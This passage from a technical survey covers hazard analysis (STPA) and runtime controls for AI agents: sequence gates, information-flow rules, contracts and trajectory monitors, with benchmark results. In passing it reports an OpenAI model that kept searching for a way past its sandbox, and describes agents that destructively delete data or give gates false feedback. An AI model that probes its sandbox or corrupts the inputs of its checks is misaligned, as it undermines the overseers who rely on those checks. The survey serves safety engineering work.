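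The two deletions show how abstraction can save work. The analysts could first ask which commands the agents give as a group, regardless of who gives them. This leaves four cases: neither deletion, the table only, the snapshot only, or both. If somebody needs the data and only one snapshot exists, only the last case is hazardous. Because it makes no difference which agent deletes what, these four cases replace the 1,024 combinations for the five agents. In a cockpit, it can matter a great deal who gives a command, so the analysts would have to split some cases by who gives it.

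Kopeikin tried the extended method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of the same system often finds something new whatever the method. A fairer comparison would give another team of analysts the same time with ordinary STPA.

Another MIT thesis, *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, reuses analysts' existing lists of unsafe control actions to look for conflicts between controllers that different teams may have developed separately. This method may help less with a pair of commands that neither list marks as unsafe.

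Even the full table of combinations records only whether a controller gives a command, not how often, so one refund and 400 refunds fall in the same row. Checking only pairs of commands saves time but could miss a hazard like Willison's "lethal trifecta", which needs three capabilities. Twenty commands form 190 pairs, and checking every group of three would add 1,140 cases.

### Too many contexts

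Context tables become very large even for single commands. Suppose an agent has 20 commands and the analysts have identified 10 yes/no variables. Those variables give 1,024 possible contexts, so there are 20,480 pairs of a command and a context. An analyst who spent one minute on each pair would need about 341 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Checking each pair separately for all four types of unsafe control action would require 81,920 judgements and take about 34 working weeks at the same rate.

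Many variables also need more than two values. For automatic train doors, *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists the train's motion, the train's position, whether there is an emergency, whether someone is in the doorway, and how far the doors are open. Each can also be "unknown", so the first four variables have three possible values each and the last has four. That makes 324 contexts, compared with eight for the simpler version with three yes/no variables.

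Analysts don't have to consider every row separately, because one rule can fill many rows. In a table with ten two-valued variables, the rule about dropping a database table that somebody needs when no snapshot exists sets only two variables, so it fills 2⁸ = 256 rows. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) automates some of the writing by turning each critical combination of values into a safety requirement for the software, but somebody still has to decide which combinations are critical.

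Leaving out variables that don't affect a command saves more work. If each of the 20 commands depends on only three variables, the analysts consider 20 × 8 = 160 contexts instead of 20,480. But they have to choose the variables before they fill in the table, and a wrong choice can hide a multi-step hazard, as it did for whoever wrote the gate's rules in the database example.

Software testers also shorten such tables by choosing rows so that every pair of values appears together at least once. For ten yes/no variables, six rows are enough. The danger in dropping the database table depends on two values, so it would appear in at least one of the six rows. The danger in deleting a snapshot depends on three, and six rows can't contain all eight combinations of three variables, so this method might miss it.

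Analysts can also rank unsafe control actions and deal with the most important first. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, scores each controller by how many other parts of the system its decisions affect, then assigns that score to all of the controller's unsafe control actions. This may be a sensible way to compare an air traffic controller with a landing site, but it gives all of one agent's commands the same score, so the ranking can't pick out a dangerous pair among them.

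Thomas suggests starting with a few broad loss scenarios and looking for a design change that deals with each. The analysts then add detail only where they haven't found a solution. This approach suits multi-step hazards because some design changes work whatever sequence led to the danger. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect is one example, provided somebody notices in time.

### Agents with no fixed list of commands

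All these calculations assume that the analysts can list the agent's commands. They can't do this for an agent with a shell, which can run any program it can write. There are about 10⁹⁹ possible strings of 50 keyboard characters, and although most of them do nothing, the rest are too many to check. An agent that uses a browser has only a few actions, such as clicking and typing, but a list of them doesn't distinguish a click that opens a page from one that confirms a payment.

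Analysts can shorten the list of commands by grouping them by what they do, such as deleting data, sending data out or changing who has access. Carlucci and colleagues grouped very broadly, treating running shell commands as a single control action. At that level, the agent in the database example takes the same control action twice, and the analysis doesn't distinguish deleting a snapshot from dropping a table. Narrower groups would show the difference but make the list long again.

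Grouping also requires the gate to determine which group each real command belongs to. This is easy for a command that plainly deletes a file, but much harder for a script that reads a spreadsheet, reformats some of the figures and sends them to a web address, all in one action.

The company could instead replace the agent's shell with three tools, for taking a snapshot, deleting a snapshot and dropping a table. The analysts could then examine every command, but the agent couldn't do anything its designers didn't foresee. If the nightly backup failed, for example, it would have no tool for repairing the backup job. Staff would have to do the repair themselves or temporarily give the agent wider access, and such exceptions tend to stay in place after they are needed.

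For some hazards, it is better to analyse the system the agent acts on. Whatever the agent types, the tax records disappear only when the storage system removes the last copy, and the storage system accepts just a few kinds of request. The analysts can list those requests and put the gate on them. This works only if every route to the data passes through the gate, including routes like the older interface that PocketOS's agent used. Leaks are harder to prevent this way than deletions, because information can leave through almost anything the agent writes.

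### Controllers that nobody can read

A trained neural network has no readable process model that analysts could check for the false belief behind an unsafe command. Senczyszyn and colleagues designed RL-STPA, published in April 2026, for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They consider it computationally intractable to analyse all of a controller's states and actions at once when these vary continuously.

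RL-STPA keeps STPA's losses and hazards but replaces the control structure with a list of subtasks. Analysts divide a mission into phases, either by using their knowledge of the task or by grouping states in which the network's internal activity is similar. They list unsafe control actions for each phase, then run experiments to find loss scenarios, adding disturbances such as wind, faulty sensors or delayed motors and recording which conditions go with failure. The results also guide further training.

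The test case was a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and leave each package within 0.5 m of its target. Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, with 20 flights in each plotted condition. The table shows how often the drone got past a single tree.

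| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone's success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. The drone didn't turn hard enough among the three trees, and in medium wind it sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly.

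They conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of unchanging size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. Their results don't support this very well. If the 95% success rate also comes from 20 flights, it means one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than 0.25 m, one of the hazards they list. They changed the training programme to include windy flights and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for future work.

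Dividing the mission into phases can miss hazards that start in one phase and cause harm in a later one. Every obstacle test starts the drone at a fixed distance from the tree. But a drone that learns to save time by flying fast through open air might reach the forest too fast to turn in time. Each phase could then pass its own test even though the whole flight ends in a crash. Testers could reduce this problem by starting each phase from states in which the drone actually finished the previous one.

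Analysts may not need to interpret the network if they can add a safety mechanism that they can inspect. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies STPA to a neural network controller combined with a safety mechanism that acts while the controller runs. A gate could serve the same purpose for an agent that calls tools, since engineers can inspect the gate's inputs and rules. But they still wouldn't know why the agent proposed a dangerous command, so it would be hard to predict whether new instructions or more training would stop it from trying again.

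### Would other analysts find the same hazards?

The search for unsafe control actions is "highly dependent on expertise of the safety analyst", according to *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. Even two experts who follow the method correctly could disagree about whether the agent's first deletion in the database example is unsafe, if they require different numbers of copies of the data.

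Few studies seem to have measured how much human analysts disagree. The five language models that Tetteh and colleagues compared differed widely in their analyses. Human teams might agree more than the models did because they can question the engineers who built the system, or less because they don't share a program that gives every analysis the same layout.

No one has proved that STPA finds every hazard. The *STPA Handbook* claims that it can find "unknown unknowns", or problems that nobody had suspected, but that doesn't mean it finds all of them. A program can offer a stronger guarantee if it has a formal model of the system. *FASR* describes a tool that searches such a model for every way a controller's commands could deviate from the intended ones with undesirable results. The paper demonstrates the tool on an aircraft's braking control unit, and most of the nine people in a user study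 found it helpful. The guarantee covers only what the model includes. If the engineers left out backups, the tool couldn't discover that a missing backup makes a deletion dangerous.

A company could have two teams analyze the same system separately, then compare their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 50 are probably about half of all the hazards, or about 100 in total. Together the teams found 70 different hazards, so about 30 remain. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Subtle multi-step hazards are harder to find than most, so the true number missed would probably be higher.

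### Attackers and persistent agents

A nearly complete list of dangerous contexts protects well against accidents but may protect poorly against someone looking for gaps. Suppose an action is dangerous in 20 equally common contexts, and the analysts have found 19. A gate that blocks the action in those 19 prevents 95% of the accidents, but an attacker who can try each context in turn needs at most 20 attempts to get through. An agent can search for gaps without being malicious. OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for a way past its sandbox because it was trying to finish a task.

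STPA-Sec, a security version of the method developed by William Young and Leveson, extends the analysis to deliberate harm. Analysts still work back from the losses they want to prevent, instead of starting from a list of known attacks. Because STPA assumes worst-case conditions, they don't have to estimate how likely an attack is. A presentation by AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, similarly defines safety broadly enough to include intentional losses and losses of protected information.

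The main change is in the loss scenarios. In the accidental version of the database example, the backup job fails and leaves an empty file, which a gate can catch by checking the file's size. An analyst using STPA-Sec would ask how somebody could make the gate accept a worthless snapshot, and might think of an attacker who fills the file with meaningless data. Trying to restore the snapshot would reveal this, but might not reveal that an attacker had changed a few figures in otherwise normal tax records. The test would therefore also have to compare the restored records with a trusted copy.

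The agent can also give the gate false feedback, even without intending to deceive, if it can write to the backup folder or to the service that reports on backups. The analysts might therefore add a constraint that the agent must not be able to change the information the gate uses to check it.

STPA-Sec requires analysts to consider deliberate causes, but the analysts still have to think of those causes themselves, and an attacker may have more time and more attempts. Protection that doesn't depend on predicting the attack is therefore especially valuable. If the company keeps a copy of the tax records somewhere the agent's credentials don't work, the copy will survive any sequence of commands the agent can give with those credentials.

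### How well does STPA find each kind of multi-step hazard?

STPA finds omissions most naturally, because "the controller doesn't give the command" is one of its four types of unsafe control action. An analyst who applies this type to the calendar agent's emails will almost certainly ask what happens if the agent doesn't send one.

Accumulation is easier to overlook. Analysts can include a running total in the context, as in "the agent grants a refund when the day's refunds have reached the limit", but nothing in the procedure directs them to look for one. The type for commands that last too long doesn't help either, because each of the agent's 400 commands is short.

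Analyzing the loss of safe options requires a calculation that STPA doesn't include. In the hosting example, an analyst could easily write "the agent starts copying the files too late". To turn this into a rule, the analyst has to know how long the copying takes and when the old server shuts down, and connect that deadline to the earlier cancellation.

The ratings in the table are judgements based on how the method works, not measurements.

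| How permitted steps add up to harm | How well STPA finds it (judgement) | What the analysts have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Well | The agent's duties and their deadlines |
| Order and timing | Well if they can list the commands | What must come before each command, and how long a check stays valid |
| Several agents or sessions | Fairly well with unsafe combinations of control actions, otherwise poorly | One diagram with all the agents and everything they share |
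| Combination | Fairly well if the number of commands is small | A variable for the earlier step's effect, such as where a piece of text came from |
| Accumulation | Fairly well for money and other countable things, poorly for slow leaks and gradual drift | The total that matters, and its limit |
| Loss of safe options | Poorly without a separate calculation | How long each safe way out takes, and when it closes |

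## How can hazards found in advance become rules on sequences of actions?

A list of hazards protects people only if a program acts on it. Doshi and colleagues go through every step of turning a hazard into a rule for their calendar agent, which reveals a user's medical appointment in an email about a rescheduled meeting.

### From a leaked appointment to two rules

They use a shortened form of STPA. They list the people whom the agent affects, what each of them values, and the loss that follows if the agent disregards it. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value prompt news, so another loss is a delay in hearing about a change. They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss. This version has no control structure and skips the four types of unsafe control action, so it relies even more than the full method on analysts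 to think of the behaviour that could cause a loss.

The result is two requirements. A notification email may contain only the event's essential details (time, location, title and description), and nothing private, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user has authorised it. The agent must also promptly notify all other attendees whenever it changes an event.

A program can't check whether something is "personal" or "prompt", so Doshi and colleagues rewrite the requirements as two specifications. The first restricts the flow of information. All details of an event are private from anyone who isn't attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and an email must leave out any data its recipient isn't allowed to see. The coworkers in the example aren't invited to the medical appointment, so its details can't go to them. This rule depends on the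 guest list, so nobody has to judge whether a title sounds sensitive. The second specification requires each call that changes an event to be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

### Block, require, allow or confirm

The specifications feed into four tiers of rules, which something other than the agent has to enforce.

| Tier | What happens | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The gate always refuses | Private data going into an email |
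| Require | The agent has to take a further step | One email per attendee after each change |
| Allow | The action runs without a question to the user | The first notification to each attendee after a change |
| Confirm | The user decides | Including private information in an email |

The tiers can conflict. The most conservative policy that Doshi and colleagues mention blocks every email once the agent has listed the user's events, which it does to find the clash. The second specification requires an email after the agent moves a meeting, so under both rules the agent can't finish any rescheduling job that begins with listing events. They also suggest milder policies, such as hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes, or allowing emails that follow an approved template. A template would be safest if an ordinary program filled in the new time from the meeting's record, because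 the text would then never pass through the model.

The "require" tier has its own problem, because a gate that can only permit or block actions can't make an agent send anything.

To enforce the first specification, the gate also needs information on which data is private. MCP, the standard connector for tools, currently offers only a few optional hints. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to supply labels stating what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A gate could then block data labeled "private" from any tool that writes to the outside world. If the label for personal information reads "unsure", the gate would prompt the user. A wrong label defeats the rule, so a company would have to restrict its agents to its own tools and those of trusted vendors, or have somebody certify the labels.

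### Searching every short run

Doshi and colleagues checked their design in Alloy, a tool that takes a logical description of a system and searches every possible run up to a set length. Their description covers the tools, the messages between them and the labels on each message. They used Alloy to search for leaks, which they defined as private data reaching a tool without authorisation. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found runs with leaks, including one that emails private data to an outsider. With the rules, it found no leaks, but it still found useful runs in which the agent reschedules an event and emails the participants.

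That is good evidence that the rules fit together in the model, and the search doesn't assume the agent behaves sensibly. The length limit matters for hazards that accumulate. With refunds of $90 and a daily limit of $2,000, the first violation comes with the 23rd refund, so a search of all runs up to 20 steps would miss it. If a model has N states, a search up to N − 1 steps is enough, because the shortest route to any state never visits the same state twice. But tracking a running total in dollars makes N large.

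The search also treats the labels as correct. Doshi and colleagues left it to future work to build an engine that enforces the rules, test the rules on a live agent, and measure how many risky interactions their process catches. They chose a narrow agent because they consider it hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) objects that contracts derived from STPA require somebody to list the hazards at design time, and proposes evaluating policies against the live state of the system instead. That evaluation uses more current information, but somebody still has to write the policies.

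### A state machine for the database

A simple program can enforce a rule on the order of actions. In the database example, the agent must not drop a table that somebody needs unless a restorable snapshot exists. A gate can enforce this constraint with a state machine, a program that tracks which of a few states it is in and moves between them when certain events occur. This state machine has three states, and it also protects the last snapshot from deletion after the table is dropped.

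| Current state | A test restore succeeds | The agent asks to delete the last good snapshot | The agent asks to drop the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | Move to "table and snapshot" | Doesn't arise | **Block** |
| Table and snapshot | Stay | Permit, move to "table only" | Permit, move to "snapshot only" |
| Snapshot only | Stay | **Block** | Doesn't arise |

No entry leads to a state in which both copies are gone. Each table needs its own state machine, because a good snapshot of the customer list doesn't make it safe for the agent to drop the tax records.

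The rule is easy to get slightly wrong when somebody writes it down formally. In linear temporal logic, a standard language for rules about order, a first attempt might be

¬drop W good_snapshot,

where ¬ means "not" and W ("weak until") means that the ban on dropping lasts until a good snapshot exists, or forever if none ever does. But one good snapshot lifts this ban permanently, even if the agent deletes the snapshot a minute later. The rule also needs a second part,

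G (snapshot_lost → (¬drop W good_snapshot)),

where G means "at all times", so that losing the last snapshot brings the ban back.

The machine should move to "table and snapshot" only after a successful test restore, because a backup job that has started can still fail.

Where the company installs the machine determines which events it can react to. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes three places. A hook inside the agent's own software gets the most information, including which agent is acting, but has to be rewritten for each framework. A filter on the tool protocol gets every call and result in a structured form, whatever framework the agent uses. A proxy on the connection to the model's provider has to reconstruct the calls from raw traffic. None of the three can detect a colleague deleting a snapshot by hand.

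One option is to write this dependence into the rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) pairs each guarantee the agent must keep with an assumption about its environment, and gives a separate verdict on each. Here the assumption would be that snapshots disappear only through the gate. For snapshots, querying the storage system is simpler. The machine's memory is more useful for events that leave no trace in that system, such as reading a salary spreadsheet.

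### Two systems that enforce order

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has undergone tests that the calendar design has not. One of its rules lets a customer-service agent open an order only after successfully looking up the customer who owns it. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks every call before it runs. If the call breaks a rule, the model has to generate another.

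The tests used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The table shows the results for ordinary requests. "Completed" means the agent finished the task without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Kept all rules, no gate | Kept all rules, Agent-C | Completed, no gate | Completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
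| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In another 17 retail tasks, the customer wanted something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in five of these tasks without a gate and in none with Agent-C.

The 100% score mostly confirms that the software works, since it measures the same policies that Agent-C enforces. It doesn't show that those policies cover every harm. The completion figures already count a task as failed if the unguarded agent broke a rule to finish it, so blocking that task doesn't lower them. Still, these results give no evidence that strict rules on order leave an agent unable to work. The clearest drawback was the extra time. With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average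 instead of 333. On the airline tasks, that model also completed slightly fewer with Agent-C (35.8%) than with an earlier rule system called AgentSpec (38.7%), but with AgentSpec it broke rules in about a fifth of tasks.

When a gate only blocks a call, the agent doesn't learn what to do instead, and some agents just repeat the call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that also gives directions, starting from a company's written manual. In the paper's example, an agent booking a business trip must check the distance first, must not book a flight for less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left.

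Language models translate the manual into temporal logic and rules about the arguments of the agent's calls. A program then turns the temporal rules into a game on a finite graph, in which the agent chooses a call, the environment determines the result, and each position records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. The program marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. This check covers only dangers described in the manual, so it would miss a server's midnight shutdown if the manual didn't mention it.

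The gate also refuses the agent's "done" signal until the agent has fulfilled all its duties. The calendar agent, for example, wouldn't be able to finish until the emails had gone out. This is as close to the "require" tier as a gate can come, but it doesn't guarantee that the duties are fulfilled, because the gate gives up after a preset number of calls.

Anand and colleagues score a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of passing. Across four sets of tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate ranged from 21% to 62% without the gate and from 40% to 77% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, rising only from 23% to 26% on one set.

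Many tasks still fail. Some of the uncertainty comes from the language models inside the system. One of them converts the user's request and any free-text results into events for the graph, and if it converts a result incorrectly, the gate applies the correct rule to false information. Anand and colleagues also acknowledge that their translation procedure doesn't prove that the formal rules match the manual.

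Both systems enforce an existing policy instead of starting from a hazard analysis. If the database company used either system to enforce its original limits, the system would permit both deletions.

### The price of tracking information

Rules on the flow of information, such as the first calendar specification, block far more useful work. A language model reads everything in one context, so any earlier text might influence what it writes next. This leads to what security researchers call label creep. Once the calendar agent has read the title of the medical appointment, a strict gate must treat all its later emails as private, including "The meeting is now at 3 p.m."

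*SPA* (2026) measured how flow control affects safety and task completion on the AgentDojo tasks, using an agent that has to plan before it acts. Without flow control, four attacks succeeded (at most 0.4%). With it, none succeeded in 949 runs, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The flow check stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the agent tried to pass untrusted tool output to a tool that accepts only trusted data. An example would be paying the amount printed on an invoice. Planning first had already prevented nearly all the attacks, so the flow check added little safety while greatly reducing the number of tasks completed.

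*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports similar drops in task completion elsewhere. A system called TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without its flow rules and 8 with them. CaMeL, a design that separates an agent's planning from its handling of untrusted data, completed 18 of 48 banking runs with its rules on.

Several designs try to recover some of this lost work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which stores a tool's result in a variable hidden from the model whenever reading the result would raise the security label of the context. The calendar agent could then move the meeting without reading its title. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent recover from a blocked step instead of abandoning the task. It reports that agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 guarded runs. However, its corresponding author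 works for a vendor, Archestra, and the result holds only for the policies tested.

Flow control can save work if a company would otherwise have a person approve each risky call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents with flow control needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human approvals to complete the same share of tasks.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting the work among several agents would limit the spread of labels. They simulated thousands of tasks without a language model, marked some tool calls as sensitive, and counted the share of calls that ended up with the sensitive label. Connecting agents directly reduced that share, because data didn't have to pass through agents that had no use for it. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20,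 routing everything through a central agent gave the label to about 5 percentage points more calls than direct connections did. Adding agents and concentrating the sensitive tools in a few of them also reduced the share.

But each connection needs monitoring. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. The excess spread of labels also grew with the number of calls in a task, which is a problem for long runs. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents prevents label creep completely, and that a system also needs a controlled way to lower a label. In the calendar design, the user's confirmation lowers the label. Requests for confirmation would need to be rare, because people readily approve prompts.

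### Contracts at runtime

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) propose combining such rules with evidence that the agent has done its work. The preventive half of their contract blocks dangerous actions. Under the evidential half, a task counts as complete only when the trajectory contains evidence that a program can check without relying on the agent, such as a rerun of the tests or a comparison of database snapshots. For the calendar agent, the mail server's record of an email to each attendee would be enough.

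Checking for evidence before an agent submits its work suits omissions well but is still rare. Of 12 public agent systems that Ng and colleagues examined, only two documented anything like such a check, and one of those was a benchmark. They also judged that a working set of controls would have fully prevented 40 of 52 known incidents, but this is their own assessment of a hypothetical. They acknowledge that evidence at the end of a task comes too late to prevent a deletion.

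The paper's central theoretical claim gives a condition for combining gates. If monitors h₁, …, hₙ enforce safety properties φ₁, …, φₙ respectively, and no two monitors react to the same events, then running them together enforces all the properties. The paper derives this from standard results on combining finite-state monitors.

The proposition is correct but protects against less than it may seem to. The original database gate satisfies it. One monitor reacts only to snapshot deletions and enforces the 7-day limit, while another reacts only to table drops and enforces the 30-day limit. They share no events and together enforce both limits, yet the tax records are still lost. A monitor has to react to both kinds of deletion to ensure that one copy remains. Combining gates preserves the properties already written, but it does not add the missing one that would prevent the multi-step hazard.

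Useful rules often share events, as the two calendar rules share the sending of an email. For rules that share events, Ng and colleagues fall back on a more general method whose computation can grow exponentially. Ten monitors with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. Running them still takes little computation, because the gate only has to update each monitor and block any action that at least one of them rejects. Checking in advance that the rules don't contradict each other takes much more, though a computer can do it easily for a few small monitors. The calendar example shows why this check is worth doing.

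### Extending autonomy one step at a time

If nobody can list every dangerous sequence, a regulator could limit the length of sequences instead. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposes letting an agent take T steps before it must consult a person, once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 steps are "strongly acceptable", meaning very low in risk. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other global catastrophes, and offers the rule as a baseline for discussion. The rule is attractive because a regulator can count actions without observing the state of the world.

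The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. An agent with 20 commands has 400 two-step sequences and 3.2 million five-step sequences. At one test per second, testing every five-step sequence would take 37 days, and testing every ten-step sequence would take about 320,000 years. These figures don't include variations in the commands' arguments or the starting state, although Osogami wants sequences to be safe from any state that normally occurs. He would accept evidence such as past performance instead of a test of every sequence, but past performance covers only the sequences that agents have happened to produce, a tiny fraction of those possible.

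A more basic weakness of the induction is that trials of shorter sequences can't establish the condition it relies on. In the paper's appendix, a sequence is strongly acceptable if every sequence close to it is acceptable. When closeness means a difference of one step in length, that includes every sequence one step longer. The move from T − 1 to T then holds by definition, and the only difficulty is showing that the shorter sequences are strongly acceptable. The tax records survive every trial in which the database agent is limited to one action, because it can delete a snapshot or drop a table but not both. With two actions, it can do both, and the records are lost. To know beforehand that the first deletion left no room for a second, somebody would have to count the remaining copies, which means observing the state after all.

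A limit on sequence length does help with accumulated harm, and it needs no induction to do so. If each refund is at most $100 and a person checks the account after every 20 refunds, the agent can lose at most $2,000 between checks. Osogami also suggests counting only actions with outside effects, so that thinking doesn't use up the agent's allowance.

The limit is less effective against hazards whose actions fall on both sides of a check. If the person who approves the agent's next actions doesn't know that it has just deleted the last snapshot, the count starts again and the agent drops the table. Two agents can also cause the same loss with one action each. Osogami would count the joint actions of agents that work together, but he has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance.

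## How well do monitors that read the whole trajectory work?

A rule on sequences stops only the sequences that somebody thought to forbid. A trajectory monitor judges an agent's next action in light of the actions and observations before it, or judges the whole run. Developers usually train it on examples of safe and unsafe runs. OpenAI added such a monitor for its long-running model, and four research groups published their own between May and October 2026, with figures for how much they catch.

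### From the steps so far to a decision

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that keeps a running summary of the agent's run. Before each action, a language model converts the user's task, the agent's latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network combines these with its summary of the earlier steps and predicts how the action would change the summary. The summary has a fixed size, so the network does no more work at step 500 than at step 5. But a detail such as the date of a snapshot may drop out of the summary before it becomes relevant.

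DreamGuard calculates two scores from the predicted summary. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether this action would do harm now. The prefix-risk score estimates whether the run is heading towards a hazardous action, and the monitor averages it over recent steps in two ways, one with a longer memory than the other. It then combines the scores with a rule called noisy-or, which in its basic form is

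S = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c),

where a is the weighted immediate-hazard score and b and c are the two weighted averages. If they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, S is 0.76, so several moderate warnings can add up to a strong one. The monitor blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score is above one threshold, holds it if S is above another, and otherwise lets it run.

To set thresholds, Lin and colleagues take the highest score from each safe run and choose a threshold that only a certain share of those runs exceed. This matters because a monitor can raise a false alarm at any step. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one. The method controls false alarms only for runs like those used to set the threshold, and much longer runs would probably trigger more.

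The prefix-risk score is trained to rise at most three steps before a hazardous action. Its training target is 1 at the hazardous action and at the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and zero earlier than that. If the database agent deleted the last snapshot ten steps before dropping the tax table, the target at that step would be zero, as if the deletion were harmless. The network could still keep the deletion in its summary and raise the score as the agent got closer to dropping the table.

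Labelling every step takes a lot of work, so *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor with only one label per run. A recurrent network tracks how a language model's internal activity changes as it processes the agent's steps, and estimates the chance that the run will turn out unsafe. For safe runs, training pushes the estimate down at every step. For unsafe runs, training gives little weight to early steps and more to later ones, because a run that ends badly often starts innocently. Li and colleagues also tried copying the "unsafe" label to every step of an unsafe run. The monitor then raised an early alarm in 86.9% of unsafe runs, but only 56.6% of its early alarms were correct.

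It is hard to know what such a network has learned. In TRACES, the pattern most strongly associated with unsafe runs was an agent continuing after its tools returned irrelevant web pages. This could be a real warning sign or a quirk of the benchmark's synthetic runs.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, fine-tuned a small language model to read the request, the history and the proposed action, and output a verdict and the type of risk. For training, they generated runs with one unsafe action, kept everything before that action, and wrote two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safer way to do the job. All three versions share the same history, so the model can't separate them by flagging certain tasks.

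Multi-step hazards require the opposite kind of pair, in which the same action follows different histories. For example, the command to drop the tax table is identical whether or not a snapshot remains. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *StepSafe*, where they pair each unsafe run they generate with a harmless one that differs in a single detail. That detail may be an action, but it may also be a permission, a recipient or the source of some information.

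### When does an alarm come too late?

Gu and colleagues mark three moments in an unsafe run. The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible, the boundary is the first action that breaks the policy, and the last preventable step is the last point at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. Suppose the database agent lists the snapshots and finds that the newest is 9 days old. That is a signal, because the nightly backups must have stopped. Dropping the table after deleting the last snapshot is both the boundary and the last preventable step, because the records can't be recovered afterward. With a 48-hour delay like Railway's, the last preventable moment would come two days later.

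An alarm after that moment may help the company avoid a repeat, but the records are gone. A benchmark that scores only completed runs counts such an alarm as a success. In ATBench, a set of recorded agent runs, TRACES flagged 91.9% of the unsafe runs once they were complete, but only 41.4% before they finished. At least half of the unsafe runs therefore set off an alarm only at the end. Some of the early alarms may also have come after the harm, because Li and colleagues measured only whether an alarm came before the run finished, not whether it came before the harm.

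StepSafe can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop the action. Its reward in training depends on the stage of the run.

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if the harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the boundary, before the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
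| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking earns the highest reward while there is still time for an answer. In the database example, somebody could ask the accounts department whether it needs the table. Stopping a harmless step loses as much reward as letting irreversible harm through. A company that could lose its tax records might weight these errors differently.

On unsafe runs, the 4-billion-parameter version of StepSafe first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of cases, one step earlier in 29.4%, two or more steps earlier in 19.5%, and too late or never in 21.3%. Gu and colleagues consider the very early interventions a drawback because they can stop work unrelated to the harm.

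Lin and colleagues count early intervention as an advantage. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.6 steps. If the early alarm reflects a real signal, such as the failed backups, those steps give people time to fix the problem. But a monitor that flags the whole task as suspicious will also raise an early alarm, and lead time alone can't distinguish the two cases.

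Gu and colleagues tested this better by matching 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task and checking whether a monitor flagged only the unsafe one. The 4-billion-parameter StepSafe did so in 75.5% of pairs and flagged both runs in 16.5%. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B flagged only the unsafe run in 36.4% of pairs and flagged both in 55.0%. Much of its apparent ability to catch unsafe runs came from flagging most runs, whether safe or unsafe.

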